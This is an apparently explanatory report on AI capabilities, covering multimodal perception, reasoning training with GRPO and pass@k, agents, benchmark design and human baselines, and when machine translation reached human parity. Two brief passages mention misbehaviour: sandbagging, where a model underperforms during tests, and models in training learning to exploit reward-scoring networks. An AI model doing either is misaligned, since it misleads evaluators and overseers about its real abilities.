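# Multimodal, Reasoning and Agentic AI Capabilities: What They Are, How Fast They Arrive and How They Are Tracked

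## What is an AI capability, and when has one arrived?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can perform many tasks, such as summarising a contract, writing code or describing a photograph, whereas most earlier AI programs performed only one. Since 2023 these models have gained the ability to take in images, sound and video as well as text, to work through hard problems step by step, and to carry out long tasks on a computer using tools. Companies, governments and researchers try to track how fast such abilities arrive, but they can disagree about the dates even when they agree about the facts, because they may define "capability" and "arrive" differently.

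### How developers make a language model

Most of these systems are built around a language model. A language model is a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them. The network processes data in small units called tokens. A token can be a word or part of a word, a patch of an image, or a short slice of sound. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the chatbot's answer is complete.

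Pre-training is the first and largest stage. At each position in an enormous collection of data, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that really follows, then shifts the weights so that this token would have been a little more probable. In symbols, for a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it looks for weights $\theta$ that make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

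A model's weights come to encode things like the rules of grammar and the capitals of countries because they help with prediction, not because anyone programs them in. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, a pre-training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

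A newly pre-trained model continues text but does not dependably answer questions, so developers train it further. Sometimes they give it good answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, its attempts are scored, and training adjusts its weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people who compare answers. For mathematics and code, they can come from automatic checks, such as running a program's tests, which lets developers train on a great many problems without paying people to mark the results.

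Inference compute is the computation used to run a finished model. A model that writes out long working before it answers uses more of it and often gets further. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from later training and extra inference compute, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. This complicates record-keeping, because the same weights can solve a problem with a lot of inference compute and fail it with less. A claim that a model can do something is therefore incomplete unless it states how much inference compute was allowed.

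Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others sell access to closed models, whose weights stay on the developer's own servers. The same ability can therefore have two release dates, one for each kind of model. The gap in quality was modest in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two models' answers, the best closed model scored 1,503 points and the best open one 1,454. On a chess-style rating scale, a 49-point lead means winning roughly 57% of the votes.

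### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Once the best models score near the maximum, the test no longer distinguishes between them. A raw score of 70% means little by itself, so researchers often compare it with a human baseline, the score that people get on the same tasks. Stanford HAI puts many benchmarks on one chart by expressing each year's best result as a percentage of that baseline. A value of 105% means that the model's score was 5% above the human baseline. By this measure, the best models have reached or passed the human level on several older tests of image recognition and language understanding.

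The human baseline deserves as much skepticism as the model's score. "Human level" could refer to paid volunteers working quickly or to specialists given an afternoon, and on some tasks these groups perform very differently.

### Capability, tendency and use

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. An experiment on translation shows that the conditions matter more than one might expect. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 passages that are hard to translate, each with at least one rule that a good translation has to satisfy. One sentence reads: "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse is feminine, so a translator has to notice that these nurses are men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated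 the nurses as women.

The researchers then ran language models on the passages with different prompts. The models satisfied the rules on an average of 7.3% of passages with no help and 89.8% when the prompt contained the rules. The higher figure overstates their capability, because some rules give the answer away. But a rule about nurses does not teach a model Czech, so the models mostly had the knowledge that a good translation needed and failed to apply it unprompted. Asking them to write their own rules before translating raised the score only to 13.0%.

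Researchers testing what a model can do usually credit it with a capability if it succeeds when properly prompted and equipped. This is separate from what the model tends to do. A model may be able to write a computer virus but refuse every request for one, and a careless tester would record the refusal as inability. Bengio and colleagues treat alignment, meaning behaviour in line with human intentions, as a tendency. They also describe "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real capability during a test.

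Use is different again, because it depends on price, law, language and habit. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems in early 2026. Use varied far more between countries than the available models did. Over half the population used AI in some countries, while the share probably stayed below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### Three groups that overlap

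A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data. It might read figures off a photographed chart, transcribe a meeting or answer a question about a film clip, and some models also generate pictures or speech. Quality varies unexpectedly from task to task. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described systems that could create photorealistic images but had trouble counting the objects in an image.

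A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without such training answered "sugar cube" and invented a justification for every line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

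An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task ends. The software, called a scaffold, also supplies the model's tools and memory.

In practice one system often needs all three. Suppose an agent has to change the delivery address on a shop's website. The software captures an image of the screen and passes it to the model, which has to find the menus and buttons in it. The model reasons in writing that the address is probably under account settings, then outputs an instruction to click at a certain point. The software clicks and captures a new image, which now shows a pop-up advertisement. Bengio and colleagues note that such a pop-up can be enough to derail an entire task. If the agent fails this way, the model may have misread the image, reasoned badly about what had happened,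 or lost track of the plan, and the final score is the same in each case.

OSWorld, a benchmark of real computer tasks across several operating systems, is mixed in this way. Stanford HAI reports that the best score rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance. The people in the comparison failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Better image reading, reasoning and scaffolds could each account for part of the rise in the best score.

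### Four dates for one ability

New abilities are emerging in all three groups, in the ordinary sense of appearing. In this field, "emergent" more narrowly describes an ability that appears abruptly as models grow.

Machine translation, an older ability, could be said to have arrived when researchers first demonstrated it, when it was first released to the public, when it first performed reliably at a stated level, or when it came into wide use.

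On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer in New York that translated a few dozen Russian sentences into English. The system had six grammar rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, and its makers had chosen the sentences carefully. They expected machine translation to be solved within a few years. In 1966, a committee advising the US government found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and public funding shrank.

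The date of release is harder to pin down. From 1977 the Canadian system METEO translated weather forecasts from English into French, at nearly 80,000 words a day. It was useful in that narrow field, but the public could not use it to translate their own texts. They could translate them on the web from 1997 with Babel Fish, and from 2006 with Google Translate. According to Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, Google switched from statistical methods to neural networks in 2016, and anyone who regards the neural method as a different technology could reasonably date the release from then.

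Google's own figures offer a rough guide to wide use. Pitman (2021) reported in *Google Translate* that the Android app had passed one billion installs by April 2021. Five years later, Yao reported more than a billion people asking Google for translation help each month, and about a trillion words translated. An install is weaker evidence of use than a monthly user, and neither figure shows when use became wide. Still, Google had a very large translation business some time before 2021 by any sensible threshold.

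### When did machines translate as well as people?

That leaves reliable performance at a stated level, which has caused by far the most argument. In March 2018, for example, a Microsoft team announced that its system could translate Chinese news into English at the level of a professional human translator. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for a machine's translations and their scores for human translations of the same test set. Bilingual crowd workers rated translations one sentence at a time on a scale from 0 to 100, and the team standardised the ratings before testing for a difference.

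Hassan and colleagues cautioned that parity on one test set did not mean freedom from error, and they did not claim that it extended to other languages or kinds of text. The definition treats a failure to find a difference as parity, which is a weakness because a small study, or one with inattentive raters, is more likely to miss a real difference.

Within months, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk re-evaluated translations from the same dataset in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). They hired professional translators to choose the better of two versions, one human and one from Microsoft's system. When judging single sentences for faithfulness to the Chinese, raters chose the machine version 50% of the time and the human version 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. When judging whole articles for faithfulness, raters chose the machine version 37% of the time and the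 human version 52%, a statistically significant difference. Whole articles exposed errors that raters couldn't see in single sentences. In one six-sentence story, the human translator used the same English name for an app throughout, while the machine used three different names, one of which replaced "WeChat" with "Twitter".

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), a longer study by an overlapping team, found further problems. Professional translators rated the human version significantly higher than Microsoft's, while language-technology researchers who were not translators saw no significant gap. The expert group had only two people, so this result is suggestive at best. The source texts also mattered. Only half were originally written in Chinese, and the rest were translations from English, which tend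 to be simpler and so easier for a machine to translate. The finding about whole articles is the strongest reason to doubt the 2018 date.

A later date for parity has better support. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in which annotators mark the errors in each system's output and in a human reference translation. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviews the results of past contests. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the best machine system beat it in all three pairs. The exception in the earlier years was Chinese to English, where the human reference came 12th of 16 in 2023. That might date parity for Microsoft's old language pair to 2023, but the reference may also have been a poor translation, since annotators found errors in 87% of its segments.

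Others can still answer "not yet". Zouhar and colleagues collected passages that are hard to translate and scored 29 models on a subset of them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on about 42%, compared with about 99% for the human translations. Some of this gap comes from how the passages were selected. A passage entered the collection only if most of the models on the submission platform failed it and the contributor's own translation passed, so the 42% does not estimate how well a model translates ordinary text. The researchers also asked separate annotators to rate a sample of the translations. Before seeing the rules, these annotators gave the human versions 81 out of 100 and Gemini's 77. After seeing them, they gave 91 and 68. People who do not know where to look for the mistake barely notice the difference, which partly explains how parity claims and user complaints can both be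 sincere. The models in the comparison have since had stronger successors.

Observers can therefore have their facts right and still disagree about when machine translation arrived. One who accepts a tie with human translation on single news sentences would say 2018. One who wants the best system to outscore the human reference in several language pairs would say 2024. A third, who wants translation to be reliable, would say it has not arrived, because systems still mistranslate male sprinters as women. Wide use can come before professional quality, since a billion people had installed the app before 2024, and a much lower standard is enough for reading a menu or a street sign.

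Researchers could re-examine the 2018 claim because Microsoft's team published its translations and described its procedure. Human baselines for AI tests seldom come with that much detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, under what conditions, and how their test differed from the model's. Reporting in other fields falls well short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that take in images, of which 49 give a human baseline and only one states a time limit for the people tested. Someone who looks at a picture for ten seconds and someone who studies it for ten minutes will set different baselines, and readers of the other 48 reports cannot tell which kind a model has beaten.

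## What is multimodal understanding, and how well do models see, hear and watch?

Multimodal understanding is the ability to take in images, sound or video and answer questions about them correctly, usually in text. It includes noticing that a speaker in a recording sounds sarcastic. Producing pictures or speech is a separate ability.

As of late 2026, the best models match strong students on university exam questions that come with diagrams, but they fail most questions on a test of counting things that ordinary adults count correctly. The way a picture gets into a language model helps explain both results.

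### How a picture becomes tokens

A language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers, with one vector for each token. Software has to turn an image into vectors of the same kind. A common method starts by cutting the image into square patches. Cutting an image of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels gives 24 patches along each side, or 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

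The patches then go into a vision encoder, a neural network that outputs one vector per patch. The encoder combines information from different patches, so the vector for a patch of grey metal can reflect that the patch is part of a car door.

The language model can't use these vectors yet. They may have 1,024 numbers each where the model expects 4,096, and the model has not learned what the numbers stand for. A small network called a projector converts them. In its simplest form it multiplies each patch vector $z_i$ by a matrix $W$ whose values come from training:

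$$h_i = W z_i, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{4096 \times 1024}$$

The 576 resulting vectors sit in the model's input next to the tokens of the user's question, and the model treats both kinds alike. In each layer it updates every token with a weighted mix of information from other tokens, an operation known as attention. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

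where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the model computes from the two tokens. If the question is "What colour is the van?", the word "van" can draw heavily on the patches that show the van.

In this design the encoder runs once. The model can shift its attention among the 576 vectors while it reasons, but it cannot recover a detail the encoder left out unless a scaffold lets it crop the image and encode the crop. Larger images preserve more detail but use more tokens. Doubling both sides raises the count from 576 to 2,304.

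Video needs many more tokens than a single image. At 30 frames a second and 576 tokens a frame, one minute comes to 30 × 60 × 576 = 1,036,800 tokens. Stanford HAI puts the longest inputs that models accept at a million tokens or more, so a minute of video could fill one. Developers therefore drop most of the frames. At one frame a second, a minute takes 34,560 tokens, and a million tokens hold about 29 minutes. Developers can also merge neighbouring patches into fewer tokens. Both methods lose information, and a model that receives one frame a second may miss a quick action, such as a magician palming a card.

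### Learning to see from captions

An encoder needs training before its vectors are useful. The most influential method is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). The team collected 400 million captioned images from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text. Each encoder outputs a single vector for a whole image or caption.

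Training presents a batch of $N$ matching pairs. Let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_i$ the vector of its caption, both scaled to length one, so that $u_i \cdot v_j$ measures how similar an image and a caption are. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i \cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_i \cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i \cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_j \cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

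The left-hand term rewards picking the right caption for an image from all those in the batch, and the right-hand term rewards picking the right image for a caption. The number $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss penalizes near misses. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the encoders had to tell each picture from tens of thousands of others. This method, called contrastive training, doesn't require anyone to label the objects in the pictures.

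The weakness of training on captions is that they leave out visual detail. People write "station clock", seldom "station clock showing 4:52", so an encoder can match images to captions very well without recording where the hands point. For *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong, Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of images that differed visibly but had nearly identical CLIP vectors, and built 150 pairs of questions from them. People got both questions right for 95.7% of the pairs, while GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading image-reading model at the time, did so for 38.7%. Newer models have mostly fixed this problem, and *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes this test and others like it as largely saturated.

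### Adding eyes to a finished model, or training with them

The early systems attached an encoder to an existing language model. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) kept both frozen, so training did not change their weights. It compressed each image to 64 vectors, which the language model used through newly trained layers inserted between its existing ones. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues presented LLaVA, a simpler system that put a CLIP encoder and a projector in front of an open-weight language model. They first trained the projector on captioned images, then trained both the projector and the language model on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about pictures. A text-only version of GPT-4 had generated those examples from captions and object positions. LLaVA's successor used the 336-pixel encoder from the worked example above.

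The alternative is to train one model on text, images and sound together from the start. Google described its first Gemini models this way in 2023. Meta's Chameleon (2024) went further by using no separate CLIP-style encoder. It turned each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192, so the model could be trained to predict the next token for both text and images, and could output both.

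Published evidence for the advantage of joint training, in which a model learns about sight and language at once, is modest. Shukor, Fini and colleagues trained 457 models for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), all from scratch on mixed data, some with a separate image encoder and some without. They found no inherent advantage in having the encoder, and the models without one did better at small sizes. Because all the models had mixed training, the experiment doesn't show how mixed training compares with attaching a good encoder to a good language model. The leading companies no longer publish enough about their models for outsiders to tell.

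### Sound and live speech

Models process sound the same way as images. Software converts a recording into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy each pitch has at each moment, and an encoder turns slices of the grid into vectors. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper produces 1,500 vectors for 30 seconds of audio, or 50 a second. A minute of sound takes far fewer vectors than a minute of video, even when the video is sampled at one frame a second.

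Spoken conversation adds the problem of delay. Older voice assistants chained three models: one transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. The transcript left out tone, laughter and background noise, so the language model had no access to them. OpenAI reported average delays of 2.8 to 5.4 seconds for its chain, compared with 0.32 seconds for GPT-4o, which took in and produced sound directly. Even a fast model of this kind may need to decide when the user has finished speaking. Moshi, a model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, processes the user's speech and its own as two parallel streams, so either side can interrupt.

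Tests of listening cover much more than transcription. *MMAU* (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024) has 10,000 clips of speech, music and everyday sounds, with multiple-choice questions that test 27 skills, some of which require expert knowledge. When the benchmark launched, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest score of any model tested, 53%, compared with about 82% for people. Those scores are two years old, so they are weak evidence of how well models hear in late 2026.

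### Drawing a clock and reading one

Image generators often use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the user's text. This process doesn't require the system to answer questions about a picture, and the system's failures can be quite different from those of a model that interprets pictures.

Clocks show this well, because watch advertisements almost always set the hands to 10:10. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image models to draw three clocks. When the request gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. When it asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, the 20 current models got all three right in 34% of images. Describing each hand's position in words did not help (30%), but supplying a drawn dial to copy raised the figure to 75%. So these models can usually place the hands, but have trouble working out the right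 angles from a stated time.

Generation and understanding are harder to separate in video. Stanford HAI describes a Google DeepMind study of more than 18,000 clips generated by the video model Veo 3. Given a picture and an instruction, Veo 3 could sometimes trace the outlines of objects or produce a clip that solved a maze, without being trained for either task. Specialised systems still did most such tasks better.

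### University exams with pictures

MMMU is the best-known test of image understanding. It has about 11,500 questions from university exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, with images such as circuit diagrams, sheet music and medical scans. When it was released in late 2023, GPT-4V scored 56%.

Part of that score did not depend on seeing the images. In *Are We on the Right Track for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), Chen, Li and colleagues gave Gemini Pro the questions without the images, and it still answered 42.9% correctly, compared with about 22% for random guessing. Allowing for lucky guesses, the model could answer roughly a quarter of the exam without the images. Sometimes the wording gave the answer away or general knowledge was enough. Leaked questions probably helped too. One multimodal model scored 17.9 points higher without images than the language model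 it was built on, which suggests that its image training had included test questions.

Yue, Zheng and colleagues responded with a harder version of their exam, *MMMU-Pro*. They removed questions that text-only models could answer and increased the answer options to as many as ten, which cuts the expected score from guessing from about 25% to 10%. They also added a setting in which the question appears only inside the image, as in a screenshot. Scores fell by 16.8 to 26.9 points, depending on the model, according to the aggregator LLM Stats' *MMMU-Pro*.

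MMMU-Pro did not stay difficult for long. On Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon now lead with 89% each. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* no longer covers new models because the scores have saturated. Its last leader, in September 2026, was Claude Fable 5.1 with 90.6%.

Models have reached the level of a good student on illustrated exam questions, but their scores don't show that they match professionals such as radiologists. Vals AI concludes that the best models have slightly surpassed the best human experts, who scored 88.6%, but the people and the models took different tests. The people sat the original MMMU, while Vals AI uses about 1,700 questions from MMMU-Pro with four options each. Stanford HAI confusingly charts the same model scores under the name MMMU, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 88.2% in February 2026. The human experts were also final-year university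 students, three to a subject, who were allowed to use textbooks.

Video-MMMU applies the idea to lectures. It asks three kinds of question about each of 300 educational videos, which average more than eight minutes. Perception questions ask for details from the video, comprehension questions ask about the concept taught, and adaptation questions require applying that concept to a new problem. In the public leaderboard results that Stanford HAI used, no model scored above 66%, compared with 74.4% for people. But the leaderboard was far behind the scores companies reported. OpenAI reported 84.6% for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google reported 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro that November.

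A model can get a high overall score using knowledge it had before the lecture, so it is more interesting to measure how much watching the video improves its answers to the adaptation questions. Human experts gained 33.1%, and the best model tested, GPT-4o, gained 15.6%. About a third of the models did worse after watching the video. These models were from 2024 and 2025, and repeating the measurement with current ones would be more useful than another overall score.

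### Clocks, ropes and bookshelves

Models can pass illustrated engineering exams, but in September 2025 they still misread most clock faces. ClockBench, a test by the developer Alek Safar, has models read the time on 180 clock faces. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* also has them add or subtract time, rotate a hand and convert to another time zone. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at launch, reading 13.3% of the clocks correctly.

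In March 2026, GPT-5.4 read clocks correctly 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people, according to Stanford HAI. By mid-September, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7%, according to *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026). The claim that AI can't tell the time is therefore out of date, but a model that misreads one clock in three is still too unreliable to depend on. Stronger models have come out since.

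In the results that Stanford HAI reviewed, models that misread a clock were typically off by one to three hours, while people who misread one were typically off by three minutes. Errors of hours suggest that the model mixed up the hands. The input also has little fine detail. On a clock that fills a 336-pixel image, the tip of the minute hand moves about one patch width per minute, and the tip of the hour hand moves less than a pixel per minute.

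Illingworth argues that scores rose quickly because anyone can generate endless labelled clocks, so the gap closed once a benchmark drew attention to it. An experiment described by Stanford HAI is partial evidence against this. Researchers trained models on 5,000 synthetic clocks, and the models improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs or distorted dials, though a larger and more varied set might have worked. Outsiders cannot tell whether Illingworth is right without seeing the developers' training data. The answer matters because practice on clocks would not teach a model to follow a tangled rope.

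In July 2026, the leading models still did poorly on tasks that require looking back and forth across a picture, such as tracing a rope through its crossings or counting fabric patches that match a template. Zhang and colleagues built 17 such tasks, with five items each. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the items and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. The test is small, and an image generator redrew the scenes to look realistic, which could have altered a few counts. But people could hardly have scored 96% if that had happened often.

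Newer models do better on newer tests but still fall well short. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about things a picture or clip implies but doesn't show outright. One example, from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), asks whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf. The shelf has gaps with room for both. Researchers asked three leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, the question three times each, and every answer was that the books would not fit.

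GPT-6 Astra got 53.6% overall and people got 93.1%. Selection raised the human score, because reviewers threw out every question they disagreed on, leaving 15% of the original pool. But the questions do require sight, because GPT-6 Astra fell to 6.6% with the pictures and clips removed, whereas a model that couldn't see the images once scored 42.9% on MMMU. Video was harder than still images for 23 of the 25 models. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of the failures to misreading what was visible and only 5% to faulty logic. Progress has been quick here as well, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%.

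GPT-6 Astra's lowest scores are in counting. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,876 visual questions that three ordinary adults each answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra came first with 65.6% overall but scored only 27.5% on counting, even with three attempts at each question and only one correct answer needed. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already found easy, so the scores are low by design and don't measure how often GPT-6 Astra miscounts in ordinary use. Still, a model near the top of MMMU-Pro failed all three attempts at many questions that untrained adults answer correctly.

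Letting a model re-examine an image helps somewhat. On Zhang and colleagues' tasks, agents that wrote and ran their own image-analysis code scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, but often did not detect when the code had gone wrong. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, gives every model tools for inspecting the image and counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds in all three attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 64%. More inspection did not reliably improve accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored one point higher.

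Models do not trail people on every spatial task. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, agents draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of its rooms, and are scored on how well the plan captures the connections between rooms. Gemini 4 Carbon ties the human score of 0.586, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so people find this hard too. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other general-purpose systems on 55 computer-vision benchmarks. The systems did best where they could interpret a scene or organise it around objects. They fell further short on tasks that needed precise distances and shapes, consistency from frame to frame, or specialist knowledge of fine visual detail.

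## What are reasoning improvements, and how are they produced?

A reasoning improvement makes a model better at solving problems whose steps depend on one another, such as geometry proofs, logic puzzles and bugs in long programs. Developers produce these improvements by training the model to write better intermediate steps before it answers, and by letting it write more of them.

### From worked examples to majority votes

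A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it outputs. If it is asked for 17 × 24 + 389 and writes no intermediate steps, it has to produce the first digit of the answer straight away. If it first writes 17 × 24 = 408, that result becomes part of its input, and only an easy addition is left.

In 2022, researchers at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples and the model imitates them by writing out its own steps. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 18% to 57% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. PaLM's weights had not changed, so the model could already do much of this arithmetic when given the right prompt.

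A second Google team had PaLM answer each question 40 times and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy to 74%. Majority voting works because correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. If a model is right 40% of the time, the correct answer will usually win the vote as long as no single wrong answer comes up nearly as often. Voting lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

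*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this early work with the ideas behind later training: sampling many solutions, checking them against an outside signal, and making the successful ones more likely.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company used reinforcement learning to train the model to write long chains of thought, but published little about the method. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

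Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, with no human-written solutions to imitate. Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. Simple automatic checks gave one reward for a correct result and another for putting the working between the required markers. Neither reward depended on the quality of the working. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score answers here, because a model in large-scale training can learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

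The training algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For a question $q$ with sampled answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$, it adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

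$\rho_i$ is the probability of an answer under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The advantage $A_i$ measures how much better the answer scored than the rest of its group. $J$ increases when good answers become more likely or bad ones less likely. The clip removes any benefit from raising a good answer's probability beyond $1+\varepsilon$ times its old value. The last term, $\beta D_i$, is a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

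The advantage comes from the group's rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0, leaving the format reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

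An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second network to predict how well the model will do on each question. GRPO instead estimates this from the scores of a group of the model's answers to the same question, which takes less compute. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GRPO as the de facto algorithm for training on verifiable tasks.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 answers brought it to 86.7%. Its answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and began to include checks and changes of approach. Part of the rise came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when accuracy and answer length both jumped.

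Leaked problems may also have raised scores. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while the tested models, including R1, scored lower. This would make sense if the 2024 problems were in the models' training data. But leakage is hardly enough to explain a 62-point rise during training, because the model already had the same pre-training data at the start.

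R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek added example conversations, a reward for staying in one language, and training on general requests. The language reward slightly lowered performance.

### What more computation buys

In OpenAI's results for o1, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of inference compute, as is usual, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the compute again. On AIME problems, o1 scored 74% with one answer per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring model picked the best of 1,000. The first nine-point gain took 64 times as much computation as a single answer, and the next ten points took about 16 times as much as the 64-answer vote.

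Models that reason for longer also take longer to answer, and some of that reasoning is wasted. Shojaee and colleagues found that, on easy puzzles, models often reached the correct solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones.

More computation helps a given model, but a better model may need far less of it, so token counts are a poor guide when comparing different models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents the same 50 physics problems. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and processed 37 million tokens, at about $2.33 a problem. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 and processed just over a billion tokens, at about $0.75 a problem.

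### Does training create ability or make it dependable?

R1-Zero may have improved because reinforcement learning taught it to solve problems it could not solve before, or because the training made it usually produce solutions that it had previously produced only occasionally.

Researchers try to separate these with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. From $n$ attempts of which $c$ are correct, the standard estimate is

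$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

In a hypothetical test of two problems, a base model solves each one in 10% of attempts. After further training, it always solves the first and never the second, so its pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%. But given 128 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. Across tests of mathematics, code and visual reasoning, trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. In a separate training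 run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had not produced new reasoning patterns. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did increase the range of problems a small model could solve.

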